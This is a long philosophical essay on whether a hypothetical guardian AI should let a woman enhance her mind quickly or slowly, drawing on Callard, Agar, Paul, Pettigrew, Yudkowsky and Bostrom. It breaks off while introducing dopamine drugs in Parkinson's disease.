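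Adolescence is also a limited model. Teenagers have values in this full sense and often outgrow them, but a fifteen-year-old has already done most of her cognitive growing. The enormous growth happens earlier, when a child values very little. The woman would go through enormous growth with a full set of adult values, which nobody has ever done, and a guardian can't remove that difference.

Adults sometimes miss childhood, but few conclude that they should never have grown up. Agar uses the analogy with growing up to argue against radical enhancement, and the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) introduces its discussion of him with Lewis Carroll's wish to be a child again for one summer's day.

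Children also grow up among people who have already grown up. In a passage from her 2018 book *Aspiration*, quoted in DemystifySci's *Become Your Future Self*, Callard says that adults trying to acquire new values can see that their own ideas of what is valuable are insufficient, and that they need similar help from people such as parents, teachers and coaches. A guardian AI could know more psychology than any parent and would never lose patience, but it has never been an ordinary human who became a hundred times cleverer.

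Volunteers who went first could supply some of what the guardian lacks. On the slow schedule, a volunteer one doubling ahead of the woman would have lived at that level for up to thirty years and might still be close enough to her to explain it, whereas on the fast schedule the volunteer would have reached it only yesterday. A volunteer may approve of the change only because it has changed her, but the same is true of adults who recommend growing up.

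Billions of people have grown up along a route that evolution shaped, so parents and doctors know roughly what to expect at each age and can often tell when something has gone wrong. Bostrom would not accept evolution as an authority on what is good for anyone. He points out that a man today might best spread his genes by donating as much sperm as possible to fertility clinics, but nobody thinks that is the best life for him. In another essay, *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, he rejects nature as a general guide to what is desirable, although he grants that "Not all change is progress."

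I think he is right that evolution's goals are not ours, but growing up, which so many people have survived with working minds, is still better tested than an enhancement nobody has tried. To build a similar record for enhancement, a guardian would have to let people try it and then wait. Checking whether their values last fifty years would take fifty years, however quickly they were enhanced. The guardian might simulate the results instead, but a simulation detailed enough to predict what a person will come to love might itself be a person undergoing the experiment.

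In one respect enhancement compares well with growing up, since the woman can choose it and children cannot. A guardian could give her this choice in full. Having a choice also means having an acceptable alternative. A child who never developed adult capacities would be unfortunate largely because she would depend on other people all her life. Bostrom argues that if people normally matured into posthumans, we would regard failing to do so as a misfortune too. Perhaps we would, but an unenhanced person in that world would be living among people who had all outgrown her. A thirty-year-old under a guardian's protection can decline enhancement and still have a good human life, even if she misses something better.

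Taking childhood as the model would also put the guardian in the position of a parent. Parents make children go to school and eat what is good for them, and they don't wait for the children to see the point. Callard thinks this suits young children but that treating college students this way is disrespectful. Even if she knows more than her students about what makes a life go well, she cannot claim the authority to work out the meaning of their lives for them. If a professor lacks that authority over an eighteen-year-old, a guardian needs a different model for a woman of thirty.

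### Working towards values one only partly grasps

Callard's own model for adults is aspiration, the work of acquiring a new value for its own sake. She contrasts it with self-cultivation, in which people change themselves to serve values they already have. For example, when she was a vegetarian visiting relatives in Hungary, she came to think that a good guest would eat and enjoy the meat they cooked, so she set about learning to like it. She valued hospitality before, during and after the change, and she knew exactly what she stood to gain.

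Becoming a classicist was different. As a college senior she could have said only that she wanted something like a fulfilling life. She translated thousands of pages, composed Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She was trying to learn to care about the ancient texts, and gradually she did. She eventually left classics for philosophy, so even an aspiration that is going well may not last.

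Thomason (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard's "Aspiration"*, explains how such a project can be rational. The reasons for it are proleptic, like Daniel's reason for listening to jazz. They appeal to who the person is now and also anticipate who she is trying to become. She knows her idea of the goal is not quite right and expects to correct it along the way.

The woman's position seems similar. Bostrom notes that a child finds it hard to understand romantic love or why adults fuss about it, and suggests that we may all be in that position with posthuman emotions. On Callard's account, the woman could still rationally work towards such emotions if she has some inkling of what is good about them. Her values would change, but through her own efforts and in a direction she had chosen.

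Callard's purest case is the undergraduate who doesn't know what she is aspiring to. Many of Callard's students had never heard of philosophy before college, and she herself came to classics through physics. She thinks colleges make this possible by offering almost any subject a student might turn out to want, along with friendship, politics, sport, and some freedom from having to produce anything useful. They also provide experts who help a student once she commits to their field, without taking the place of her parents. A guardian could offer more subjects and more leisure than any university, but it would find it harder to avoid becoming a substitute parent, because it has power over everyone and must keep them safe.

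The theory has limits as a guide to enhancement. In the 2017 article, Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better, so a guardian can't use her account to judge whether a new value is worth acquiring. Her account may also describe only a minority of cases. Thomason imagines getting up early because it is her only chance to exercise, then waking early on other days too, and eventually discovering that she is a morning person. She has changed gradually, for reasons she could explain, without aspiring to anything. A slow schedule would give the woman time to aspire, but also time to change in ways she never set out to.

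Another critic, in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, accepts that Callard has noticed something real but finds her theory baffling. The critic objects that aspirants, as Callard describes them, respect their pursuits intellectually without wanting to engage in them. Most people who take up music presumably like some of it already. If the same is true of enhancement, the woman will be led by interests she has now, so it matters a good deal whether they survive the first few doublings.

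### Whether the work can be hurried, or an implant can replace it

In *Aspiration*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting with the economist Robin Hanson, Callard calls aspiration a "temporally extended process" rather than something like suddenly waking up, partly because the steps have to come in order. When she first wanted to be philosophical, she thought it meant being better at debate and able to quote a lot of philosophers. She could see how much more there was only after she had made some progress.

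This requires a sequence of steps, but not any particular number of years. If the woman's mind ran 11,000 times faster, she could in principle go through the same sequence in far less calendar time. But her surroundings would still change at their usual speed, and Callard says that aspiration is partly passive, since nobody comes to love Paris without its lights and sounds acting on them. Aspiration also depends on other people. Callard's best teacher used to answer her in class with "Another sentence", and she would find she had more to say. If saying this takes a second, the woman would experience a wait of about three hours to hear it. She could speed up the process only if her teachers' and friends' minds ran as fast as hers, or if the guardian taught her itself.

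One doubling a day at ordinary speed is different, because she would have only a day to explore what each new level made visible. Callard needed years to find out that she would not remain a classicist. Thomason adds that trying is hard to tell from pretending, especially early on. Someone who takes up yoga may not know whether she feels relaxed or is only telling herself so, and her friends may not know either. This often becomes clear with time. Someone who thinks she is beginning to appreciate a posthuman good could face the same uncertainty, which is a reason to wait between steps even if the steps themselves are safe.

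Now suppose an implant could turn the woman's indifference to classical music into love overnight. *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book in The Philosophers' Magazine, contrasts aspiration with taking a drug that reduces a craving for alcohol or cigarettes. Someone who takes the drug changes one desire for the sake of another she already has. By that standard, choosing the implant would not be aspiration, though it might be self-cultivation if, for instance, she wanted to love music because her sister does.

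Callard's test for whether a change is a person's own work points the same way, though less clearly. The test is whether the person changed because she saw a reason to be in the new condition. The woman did have a reason for choosing the implant, unlike someone whose friends cut her hair while she sleeps. But she did not come to love music by hearing what is good in it. Callard tells Hanson that people who value something can usually say what is good about it, and on the first morning the woman might have nothing to say. If the implant also gave her opinions about Mozart and memories of a hundred concerts, she would seem to have learned to love music, although she had learned nothing and most of her concert memories would be false.

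Hanson doubts that the distinction matters so much. Someone who tries mushrooms and enjoys them may just have discovered that she was already someone who likes them, and perhaps learning to love Paris is the same kind of discovery on a larger scale. If so, making the discovery quickly would leave her basic values unchanged. Callard accepts that there is a spectrum, and that at one end you only have to try the thing. But an implant that creates the liking differs from trying mushrooms, because it would work just as well on somebody who would have hated them.

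Bostrom's comparison with health helps to separate two things an implant might do, which are to give someone a new ability and to make her love what it lets her experience. He argues that health, unlike an Olympic medal, is worth having however one gets it, and that posthuman capacities are like health. This seems right for the ability to hear structure in music that no human can now hear, which the woman could acquire overnight without cheating. Whether she came to love what she heard would still be up to her, and she might need many concerts to find out.

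## Changes that also alter how the person judges them

If the woman comes to love the new music, she will probably be glad of the operation that let her hear it, but she will be judging the operation by tastes it helped to produce. The same difficulty applies to enhancement as a whole. A hundredfold increase in mental capacity is likely to change which experiences and achievements she thinks worth having, so her opinion afterwards is poor evidence of whether it was a good idea. Agar's case against radical enhancement depends largely on this difficulty.

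### The body snatchers

Agar calls a change transformative when it alters someone's mental or physical characteristics in a way that warrants a significant change in how she evaluates her experiences, beliefs or achievements. Her new evaluations are warranted because they suit what she has become, so she isn't confused in making them. McBain (2014), in *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"*, stresses that the term covers both this shift in evaluation and the alteration that causes it.

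The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes Agar's main example, which comes from the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*. Aliens take over the minds and bodies of sleeping people, who keep all their personal memories but now have the aliens' values. They can no longer feel love, ambition, desire or faith, and they don't miss any of these. Life seems far better to them without rejection, failure and fear. They also cooperate more easily than humans do, and they cite this when trying to persuade the remaining humans to join them.

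A victim who said the change was no mistake would be sincere. Agar calls such a change rationally irreversible, meaning that the person who has changed can no longer see that it was a mistake. A change can be rationally irreversible even when it is easy to undo. If the aliens gave every victim a button that restored the old self, nobody would press it. Likewise, a guardian could keep a perfect copy of the woman's original brain and promise to restore it on request, but she might never ask.

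An adult can't see growing up as a mistake either, because it wasn't one. Agar accepts that many transformative changes are positive, and growing up is his standard example. Since people approve of both good and bad transformations after going through them, he thinks they should decide beforehand, using the values they have then. In *Transformative change in Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, Agar (2018) argues that we shouldn't welcome being body-snatched even if we are convinced that we would have very positive experiences as pod aliens. On this view, even if a guardian truthfully promised the woman that she would be delighted with her new mind, she would still have little reason to accept.

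The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is suspicious of the example because the film dates from 1956, when many Americans thought that Communists were dupes whose minds an alien ideology had captured. The reviewer imagines that Romans felt much the same about early Christians, and southern segregationists about civil rights campaigners. Each group saw a threat to its fundamental values. Most people today are glad that the segregationists lost, and they don't think brainwashing made them glad. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, writes that if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes in values that now seem beneficial, such as the decline of many sexual taboos.

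Someone who refuses to change can also make a mistake she will never notice. If a posthuman life would be very good for the woman in ways she can't now appreciate, she could turn it down and remain content with her decision for centuries. Rational irreversibility therefore doesn't by itself give her a reason to stay as she is. Agar needs a further reason to think radical enhancement would be a change for the worse.

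### Why Agar accepts moderate enhancement and refuses the radical kind

Agar's further reason is that a large improvement to a capacity can be worth less than a small one when we judge both by human standards. He calls this way of judging the anthropocentric ideal, and he prefers it to the objective ideal, on which an enhancement is worth more the more it improves a capacity.

He reaches this conclusion by separating two kinds of good. External goods are results that people could also get another way, such as prize money or a cure for cancer. Internal goods are available only through the activity itself, such as the experience of working out a hard proof. Greater capacities keep producing more external goods, but internal goods increase only up to a point and then decline.

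Agar explains the decline with simulation theory, which holds that people understand each other's actions by running something like the other person's mental process in their own minds. In McBain's example, someone who has kicked a ball can imagine a little of what the footballer Lionel Messi experiences, but can't do this for "Super-Robo-Messi". The further a performance is beyond a person's own abilities, the less they can engage with it and the less the experience is worth to them. The woman can imagine solving a puzzle she can't solve today, but she can't imagine thinking with a hundred times her present capacity. By her present standards, such a mind may be useful yet give her no reason to want to experience it.

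Agar also thinks that radical enhancement threatens a person's identity. In an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher explains that the argument depends on autobiographical memory. A radically enhanced person will have new standards for what is worth remembering, so her earlier life may no longer seem worth recalling. She might lose interest in her marriage, or in the novels of Jane Austen, which Agar says we care about for what we learn from them about human beings.

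Moderate enhancement avoids these losses because the person stays within the range where her old standards still apply. Agar therefore favours it unless there are good reasons against it in a particular case. He judges enhancement only by its extent, whether it comes through genes, implants or education. McBain finds this defence unsatisfying, partly because it leaves unclear where moderate enhancement ends.

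A guardian strengthens Agar's case in one respect. If a superintelligent AI already cures diseases and advances science, nobody has to become posthuman to get those results. The woman's only reason to become posthuman would then be the experience of living that life, where Agar thinks the returns decline.

Agar's case is weaker for people who don't share his values. Blackford points out that human values needn't include a wish to remain human, and that people in many societies may naturally resent the limits of their species. Agar says that being a posthuman, or a chimpanzee, is not objectively inferior, and that becoming either would be wrong for him because of his particular values. For someone who would happily give up Austen to understand things no human can, the exchange may be a good one by her own standards. This difference matters for a guardian because its rule would apply to both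 of them.

### Danaher's question and Agar's answer

Danaher, who writes the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, asked Agar why the transition couldn't be gradual. He thought Agar was imagining something abrupt, such as uploading a whole mind to a computer, and that the abruptness broke up the person's identity. In a slower change, each stage might keep a strong link to the one before.

Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, replies that abrupt changes are intuitively more frightening, but that people can have good reason to resist gradual ones too. He argues that becoming demented overnight is a terrifying thought, but if dementia is bad, one should also try to prevent it when it comes on slowly.

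Agar is right that reaching a bad outcome slowly doesn't make it good. But Danaher asked whether radical enhancement would still be bad if it happened gradually, and the comparison with dementia assumes that it would. Dementia also differs from enhancement in that it destroys memories and the ability to reason, while enhancement might strengthen both.

The comparison is more useful for thinking about when a person can object. Someone in the early stages of dementia may be painfully aware of what she is losing, but later she may not be. If enhancement gradually wore away the woman's attachments, she might have a similar early period when she could notice the loss and stop the enhancement. On the fast schedule, that period could end within a day or two.

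The letter also considers whose judgement should prevail. Parents don't let eight-year-olds marry or join the army, even when the children argue well for it, because the adults they will become will be better informed. Agar accepts that the same reasoning applies to adults who expect to be radically enhanced. Whether their present choices are good for them depends on information that only their enhanced selves will have. But adults who don't expect enhancement may ignore what a hypothetical posthuman would think of their marriages. This gives the woman little help, because her enhanced self's authority over her depends on whether that self will ever exist, which she has yet to decide.

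Agar makes exceptions for emergencies. He would accept posthuman children if they were the only way to avoid an apocalypse, and he thinks a person may risk her identity to escape a greater risk of death, as she might jump from a car heading for a cliff. A guardian removes both emergencies. It could also offer a long life without enhancement, and Agar says this particular argument gives no reason to reject radical life extension. The woman could accept the two centuries without the hundredfold increase.

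### Reaching the radical level by moderate steps

Weak transhumanism, a position introduced in 2023, turns Agar's approval of moderate enhancement into a gradual route to radical enhancement. People enhance themselves moderately and wait until the new abilities become normal. The next generation takes another moderate step from there, and so on. Eventually people have abilities that we would call radical, although nobody has taken a radical step.

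The weak transhumanist adds three conditions:

1. The effect of each new enhancement must be moderate compared with the recipient's own baseline.
2. The baseline is the person's condition at the age of two or later.
3. Some of the enhancements must come before birth or in early childhood.

Without the third condition, someone born late in the process would grow up unenhanced and then have to take all the accumulated steps at once. On this view, an infant can take them safely because she has hardly any identity or values to lose yet.

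If capacity doubled with each thirty-year generation, humanity would reach the hundredfold level in about 200 years, as the woman does on the slow schedule. But she would receive only one moderate enhancement herself, and her descendants would receive the rest. People would keep their own values under this plan because the later values would belong to their descendants.

Weak transhumanism includes strict rules for stopping. Each generation decides afresh whether to continue, and if the only step available is a radical one, humanity goes no further. As an exception, people who stayed unenhanced while everybody else moved on may make the whole leap to catch up, after an assessment like the one some countries require for voluntary euthanasia. So even a weak transhumanist accepts that an adult who makes the leap may be ending the life of her old self.

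The plan also relies on generations replacing one another. Under a guardian that has halted ageing, the first generation would still be alive, surrounded by descendants a hundred times as capable, and many of its members would presumably want to catch up. The exception would then apply to a large part of the population.

A weak transhumanist can accept that the people at the end of the process may care as little about us as we care about *Homo erectus*. The defence is that this loss comes with an improvement in human nature, and that each generation could stop if things seemed to be getting worse. But each generation would judge whether things were getting worse by the values it had acquired along the way.

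Blackford also recommends moderate steps, though for a different reason. He notes that people often make transformative choices, such as having children or training as doctors. They manage because they have watched others do it and because their present values include some openness to change. Radical enhancement is harder because it is unknown in two ways. It would transform the person, and nobody has yet been through it, so there are no mentors or role models. In Callard's terms, it is less like an aspiration than an adventure, such as a young American's trip to Europe to "find herself". He concludes that people can reach radical enhancement only through moderate enhancement, with pauses to take stock and decide again.

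Blackford's argument supports limiting the speed of enhancement at first and relaxing the limit over time. Once enough volunteers had undergone the change, it would no longer be unknown in the second way, although Agar's objection would remain.

### Whether a slow path removes the irreversibility

Going slowly clearly helps people catch some mistakes. Suppose the first doubling leaves the woman unable to enjoy novels. She remembers enjoying them and still thinks they were a good way to spend an evening, so she sees what she has lost and can stop there. If she had gone straight to the hundredfold level, she might have lost both her interest in novels and the values that would have made her care about losing it.

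Even a small change can be rationally irreversible if it removes the standard by which the person would have condemned it. A woman who loses her sense of smell overnight has undergone a large change, but she soon knows that something has gone wrong. Now suppose an enhancement makes her 1 per cent cleverer and slightly less fond of her sister. She may not object, because she has lost some of the fondness that would have made her object. If this happens often enough, she will end up indifferent to her sister without ever having minded.

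Enhancing a person slowly keeps the changes reversible only while she retains enough of her old standards to notice what has happened to the others. When the standards change, going slowly is more likely to hide the problem. At every stage she can honestly say that she would recognise a serious mistake, and she may be right about the most recent step. She is less likely to be right about the whole process, for the same reasons that slippery slopes are hard to detect.

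A and record or a person outside the process could preserve the original standard. The woman could write down at thirty what she cares about, or her sister could decline enhancement and tell her what has changed. Either would at least make her aware of the loss, but she might not regret it. She might find her own words childish, as adults do with their teenage diaries. The guardian would then have to decide whether she had matured or effectively been replaced by someone else, and it couldn't settle this by asking her. Trial periods have the same weakness if only the enhanced person judges the result.

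### Choosing what one cannot imagine

Agar mainly asks how people judge a change after it has happened. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, asks how anyone can rationally choose such a change. She distinguishes two kinds of transformative experience. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it. In the usual example, Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. When she first sees red, she learns what it looks like. An experience is *personally* transformative if it changes a person's core preferences or what it is like to be her.

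Paul is most interested in experiences that do both, and her best-known example is having a first child. A prospective parent doesn't know what it will be like to love that child, and loving the child will change what she wants. Ordinary decision theory has no good way to handle this. The standard rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the highest total. She can estimate the probabilities, but she can't do the calculation without knowing how much the outcomes would be worth to her.

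Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non-)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, apply this to enhancement. Their argument has three premises:

1. A choice is rational, in the sense of serving the person's own values, only if she has enough relevant information.
2. Nobody can get enough relevant information about a transformative experience before having it.
3. Some enhancements are transformative experiences or lead to them.

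It follows that a person sometimes cannot make a rational choice to enhance herself. They illustrate the first premise with a game show in which a contestant who wants as much money as possible must pick one of two closed boxes. One is orange, fluffy and makes a vague noise, while the other is purple, shiny and loud. She has plenty of information, but none of it indicates which box holds more money, so there is no box she ought to pick. Similarly, the woman might know every technical detail of her enhancement and still not know whether the result is worth having.

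They don't claim that most enhancements are transformative, and they exclude ordinary novelties such as learning to swim, because a beginner can find out enough by watching other people. They also allow that a person might rationally choose enhancement for some other reason, such as wanting to explore an unknown state of mind. Paul similarly suggests that one can choose an experience to discover what it is like.

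The argument also doesn't give the woman a reason to refuse. If she can't compare a posthuman life with her present one, she can't rationally conclude that the present one is better. Lyreskog and McKeown don't think transformative enhancements should be illegal, since people are free to become parents under the same conditions. They suggest that a network of other people should help with the decision, as support groups do for new parents. A guardian would need another reason, such as the risk of harm, to justify a speed limit.

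The argument may even weaken the earlier self's authority. Lyreskog and McKeown discuss Walsh's work on advance directives, in which people state how doctors should treat them if they develop dementia. Walsh argues that dementia is transformative, so the healthy person can't know what her later self will want, and her instructions should carry little or no weight. Agar also uses dementia as an example, but to show that the earlier self may resist a gradual change. If Walsh is right, the instructions the woman writes at 30 should not bind her at 200.

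### Whether small steps teach a person what comes next

Lyreskog and McKeown don't consider whether the woman could get the missing information by advancing a little at a time. An eighteenth-century example from David Hume suggests she could. Hume imagined a man who has seen every shade of blue except one, and thought the man could picture the missing shade from its neighbours. If each level of enhancement resembles the one before it as closely as one shade of blue resembles the next, the woman can use each level to estimate what the next is like.

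Mary's case suggests the opposite. She could study a thousand shades of grey, each slightly different from the last, and still not know what red looks like. Small steps help when the next level differs only in degree, but not when it brings a new kind of experience. Nobody knows which kind of change would be more typical of cognitive enhancement. Remembering more names or following a longer proof seems to be a difference of degree, while Bostrom's posthuman language, which expresses thoughts that no unaugmented person could have, seems closer to a new kind of experience.

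Reports from people who have already been enhanced would help somewhat, but evidence from spaceflight suggests that they wouldn't fully prepare others. Many astronauts describe a profound change in outlook on seeing the Earth from space. Lyreskog and McKeown note that this effect is now well documented, which reduces the uncertainty for newcomers, but that reading about it doesn't seem to make it any less transformative. The reports also differ. Some astronauts came back with a stronger wish to protect the Earth, while Buzz Aldrin wrote that he had no goal or sense of calling after he returned from the Moon, and he struggled with alcoholism for years.

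Even if each step of enhancement reliably taught a person about the next, she would learn little at the beginning about the end. This need not stop her from starting if she can halt at any level, because she then only has to decide whether to take the first step, and part of that step's value is what she will learn from it. A slow schedule can therefore make her choices better informed than a single leap would.

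Gradual enhancement can't ensure that the better-informed person has the same preferences as the one who began. By the time the woman knows what the fifth doubling is like, she has been through four others, and she will use what she has learned to pursue whatever she then wants. Small steps can narrow the gap in knowledge that Paul describes, but they don't settle whether her earlier or later preferences should guide the decision.

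### Weighing the earlier self against the later one

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew offers a way to decide in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He treats a person's past, present and future selves like a group of people who must decide together. Each self has its own utilities, numbers that represent how much it values each outcome. The person gives each self a weight, takes the weighted average of the selves' utilities for each outcome, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

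Suppose for simplicity that the woman has only two selves, one present and one later, and that both options have certain results. Her present self rates staying as she is at 10 and changing at 4. If she changes, her later self will rate changing at 12. If she stays, her later self will still rate staying at 10. Let *w* be the weight of her present self, so that the later self has a weight of 1 − *w*. Then:

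- staying scores 10*w* + 10(1 − *w*) = 10
- changing scores 4*w* + 12(1 − *w*) = 12 − 8*w*

Changing scores higher than staying only if 12 − 8*w* is greater than 10, so *w* must be less than a quarter. If the two selves count equally, changing scores 8, so she should stay. Agar's view that people should give priority to their present attitudes amounts to a high *w*, while someone who trusts the enhanced self's judgement would choose a low one.

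The method leaves open which weight she should choose, and the natural options lead to different answers. One option, in the spirit of Parfit, is to weight a later self by how connected it is to the present one. The changed self could then never count for more than the present self, so *w* would be at least a half and she should stay.

Another is to give every year of life the same weight. If she changes within a week at thirty and lives to 230, she lives thirty years before the change and 200 after it. If we assume she held her present values for all of the first thirty, *w* is 30/230, or about 0.13. Changing then scores about 11 and wins. *w* falls further the longer the guardian keeps her alive, so the values she held at thirty count for less.

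Weighting by years also favours the fast schedule. Suppose that on the slow schedule her rating of the change rises evenly from 4 to 12 over the 200 years, averaging 8. By the age of 230, slow change scores only about 7.5 ((30 × 4 + 200 × 8) ÷ 230), below the 10 for staying. She would have to live past 520 for slow change to score higher than staying. This result depends on the invented ratings, but the reason for it is more general. If the enhanced self will love the change and the selves in between are lukewarm, a longer transition means she spends more of her life doubting that the change was worth it.

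The woman may also object that the method counts her later happiness twice. When she rated changing at 4, she may already have considered that she would be happy afterwards. If so, adding her later self's 12 counts that happiness again. To avoid this, the guardian would have to ask her to rate the change while ignoring how she will feel about it, and it isn't clear that anyone can do that.

### Whether the two selves' ratings are comparable

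A more basic objection is that the 4 and the 12 may not belong on the same scale. Economists usually derive a person's utilities from her choices, including choices between gambles. This method shows how large one difference in value is compared with another for the same person, but it does not fix the zero point or the size of the unit. Halving or doubling all the changed self's numbers would leave her choices the same but alter the weighted average, as the following scores for changing show. Staying scores 10 throughout.

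| Weight of present self | Changed self's rating counts as 6 | Counts as 12 | Counts as 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 11.2 | 22 |
| 0.25 | 5.5 | 10 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 4.5 | 6 | 9 |

Halving the original scale makes changing the worse option whatever the weights are, while doubling it makes changing the better option whenever the present self has less than 70 per cent of the weight. The choice of scale can therefore matter more than the choice of weights, and neither self's preferences determine the scale. Economists face the same problem when they compare how much two people would gain from a policy. It may be worse here, because a mind with a hundred times the capacity might feel everything more intensely, or might just use larger numbers.

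One way to set a common scale is to find something that both selves value equally. If an afternoon with her sister matters as much to the woman after the change as before it, she can use that afternoon as the unit for her other ratings. This should be easier for selves that differ only slightly, which gives the slow path an advantage. Each self could compare scales with the next, and the guardian could link the comparisons from the first self to the last.

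However, errors in the links would multiply. If each of the 6.64 doublings introduced a 10 per cent error in the same direction, the final scale would be wrong by a factor of about 1.9. A rating that should count as 12 might then count as anywhere from about 6 to 23, which is enough to reverse the decision. The guardian could avoid the chain by comparing the thirty-year-old directly with her final self, but it would need to find something that both of them still value equally.

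## How changing a brain can change what the person wants

Reasoning and wanting are not cleanly separate in the brain, which makes it harder for the woman to keep her values through enhancement. A guardian that improves her reasoning may also change what she wants. Doctors have seen a drug for stiffness and tremor turn careful people into gamblers, and there are general reasons to expect similar surprises when anybody alters a brain.

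### Why enlarging one part can unbalance the rest

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about superintelligent AI for decades, set out in 2009 the main reason that changing a brain can change what a person wants. Every part of the human brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are now, so each works properly only while the rest stay much the same. Enlarging one part changes the conditions for all the others.

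Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, which is caused by a missing stretch of chromosome 7. Children who have it are extremely sociable and show little of the usual fear of strangers. Many talk early and fluently, though some never learn basic arithmetic. Yudkowsky follows the anthropologist Terrence Deacon's explanation that the back of the cortex is smaller than normal in these children, while the frontal lobes are roughly the usual size. The frontal signals are no stronger than anyone else's, but they have less competition, so they more often direct the child towards people and speech. If this is right, changing the relative size of two brain regions changes what a child wants as well as what she can do.

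Deacon's explanation is only a hypothesis. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that the children talk well because talking is the one skill they can practise, though practice wouldn't explain the missing fear. Another pointed out that they make characteristic grammatical errors and learn a new language no faster than other people. The syndrome illustrates how an imbalance could change someone's desires, but it doesn't prove that enhancement would do the same.

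The brain's long evolutionary history doesn't make it safe to alter. Natural selection protects people against problems their ancestors faced, such as losing a few neurons, but not against new changes such as a doubling of the frontal lobe. Even in an ordinary brain, lack of sleep or a slight chemical imbalance can bring on psychosis.

Yudkowsky expects the danger to grow with each change because each uses up some of the brain's tolerance. A sixth alteration could fail after five successes, even if it is no larger than the first. On this view, the woman's later doublings are riskier than her earlier ones, whether they happen slowly or quickly.

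Some of the damage might also be hard to see. A form of madness could take years to develop, so a short trial would miss it. A person's goals might shift slightly with each change in her emotional balance, and she might never notice.

Yudkowsky still thinks an AI could make people smarter if it understood the brain well enough to predict the effects. When it altered one part, it would also adjust the five that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. He wants enhancement to be gradual, because he thinks a hundredfold leap would amount to erasing the person and putting someone else in her place.

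He therefore supports the slow schedule, but his proposal relies mostly on the adjustments for protection. An AI that could calculate all of them in advance might make them in one night without upsetting the balance. Otherwise, it would need time to see how each change turned out.

### How much change a brain can absorb

Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he made the brain sound too fragile. Biologists regard robustness as a basic feature of living things, and many people recover well from serious brain injuries. But a system that corrects deviations will tend to undo improvements too. If the brain is robust in this way, it is safer to tamper with but harder to enhance.

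Another objection is that evolution favours modular designs. Surgeons can transplant kidneys, for example, even though kidneys did not evolve to be transplanted. But a kidney has a limited job and few connections. If a person's wants came from an equally self-contained part of the brain, the guardian's task would be simple.

The objection most relevant to speed is that brains adapt if they have time. A guardian could enlarge the frontal cortex slightly, let the brain rewire itself for a few years, and then enlarge it again. This gives the slow schedule a biological purpose that it otherwise lacks. But although adaptation restores function, nothing ensures that it restores the old balance of motives, so the woman's brain could work very well and she could still want different things than before.

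Changing every part of the brain in the same proportion, for instance by speeding it all up equally, might avoid the imbalance, because the relative strength of the brain's signals would stay the same. But neurons use timing to connect one event with the next, so a much faster brain might learn badly from a world that seemed to have slowed down. Still, some kinds of enhancement may threaten a person's desires less than others. Faster thought, for example, might be safer than a larger frontal lobe, even at the same total increase.

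The last objection is that ordinary life changes people's goals all the time, and they usually don't mind. Other readers replied that ordinary life rarely turns anyone into a sadist, and that not minding a change proves little, as in Agar's body snatchers example. Ordinary life shows that some changes in a person's goals are harmless, but not how far a change can go beyond the ordinary range and still be harmless.

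### Asking why evolution has not already done it

*The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) updates a chapter that Bostrom and Sandberg published in 2009. It argues that before improving a human trait, we should ask why people haven't already evolved the improvement, and suspect a hidden drawback if we have no good answer. It mentions a strain of laboratory mice that were genetically engineered to have better memories and also turned out to be more sensitive to pain.

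An enhancement that evolution didn't give us may still be worth having if the trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass and uses about 20 per cent of its energy. Our ancestors were often short of food, and a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal. People with plenty of food and access to caesarean sections could support somewhat larger brains. The case for stimulants that reduce the need for sleep is weaker. Sleep saves energy, which now matters less, but it also has other functions that nobody fully understands, so a person who sleeps less may be giving up something important.

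Another answer is that evolution couldn't have made the improvement. It can't build silicon chips, and it has difficulty producing changes that help only when complete. A smaller appendix is more prone to infection, for example, so natural selection may have been unable to shrink the appendix away. Evolution is also slow. A recessive mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs about 9,200 generations to spread from one person in ten thousand to half the population. Bostrom and colleagues caution that if evolution could have produced the same ability by some other means, the novelty of a chip doesn't explain why we lack it.

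The remaining answer is that evolution selects for different things than we value, as Bostrom's sperm donor example illustrated. Another example in the chapter is a drug that makes people more compassionate. Extra compassion might have harmed our ancestors by leading them to spare enemies and make less convincing threats. Many people would now welcome those effects, so the drug passes the test.

The compassion drug passes the test because it changes what a person wants in a direction that the people applying the test approve of. The test can reveal hidden harms to health or ability, but it doesn't protect against value drift, so a guardian would need a separate check for someone who wants to keep her values.

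Critics have accused Bostrom and Sandberg of overestimating how well evolution works. They reply that this mistake would make their test flag too many enhancements as risky, so an enhancement that still passes deserves more confidence. That seems right for modest changes. But better food and caesareans can't fully explain why evolution never produced minds with a hundredfold increase, and the most plausible explanation is that it lacked the hardware. That explanation doesn't help the guardian predict how new hardware would interact with old motives. Bostrom and colleagues accept that devices unlike anything in nature may fit poorly with evolved systems. They also say that nobody would need the test if they understood every relevant mechanism in the body, which a guardian perhaps would.

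### A treatment for movement that changes desires

Parkinson's disease destroys cells that supply the brain with dopamine, and patients gradually lose control of their movements. To help patients move, doctors prescribe dopamine agonists, which are drugs that act on the same receptors as dopamine. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Doctors call these behaviors impulse-control disorders.

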